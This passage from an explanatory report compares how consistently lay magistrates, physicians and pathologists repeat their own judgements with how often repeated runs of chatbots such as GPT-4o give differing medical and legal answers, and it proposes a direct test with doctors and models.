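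The magistrates rated their certainty at 8.3 out of 10 on average, but the correlation between certainty and consistency was zero. In The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic*, Dhami suggests that lay magistrates find it hard to become consistent because they sit for only 35 half-days a year. The thesis gives this explanation little support, since magistrates with more years on the bench were not more consistent. Nine legally qualified, full-time magistrates had an average consistency of 0.74, compared with 0.68 for the lay magistrates, but nine people are too few to show a real difference.

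Most of the people tested were lay volunteers rather than professional judges, and they decided bail, not disputed points of law. Their results therefore cannot show whether a judge would be more consistent than GPT-4o on the appeals in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study.

### How far the comparison goes

There is little research on how often professionals change their own decisions. Ashton (2000) reviewed studies of repeated professional judgements and called knowledge of the subject "quite meager". Most of the studies were in medicine and psychology, weather forecasting, personnel management and business. Law was not among the fields listed. Benani, Meneton and colleagues (2026) reported in *How to measure intra-physician variability in clinical decision-making?* that there was still no validated way to measure how often a physician makes different prescribing decisions for comparable patients.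 They tested eight candidate methods, but only on simulated data.

The rates for people and chatbots overlap. Two runs of the same system disagreed 25% of the time on Landon and colleagues' hospital cases, while individual raters in the neck-artery study changed 2% to 25% of their referral decisions. These figures don't show that the raters were more consistent, because the hospital cases had no settled answer. The same pathologists repeated 92% of their diagnoses for one kind of sample and 53% for another, so the choice of cases can easily affect consistency more than whether a person or a model judges them.

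The closest comparison is on the footbridge dilemma, and it involves members of the public and two older models. For medical and legal advice, the evidence does not show whether professionals or chatbots are more consistent. A direct test would give Landon and colleagues' four cases to the same doctors twice, at least a month apart and mixed with many other cases. It would then compare how often each doctor changed a decision with how often two runs of each model differed.
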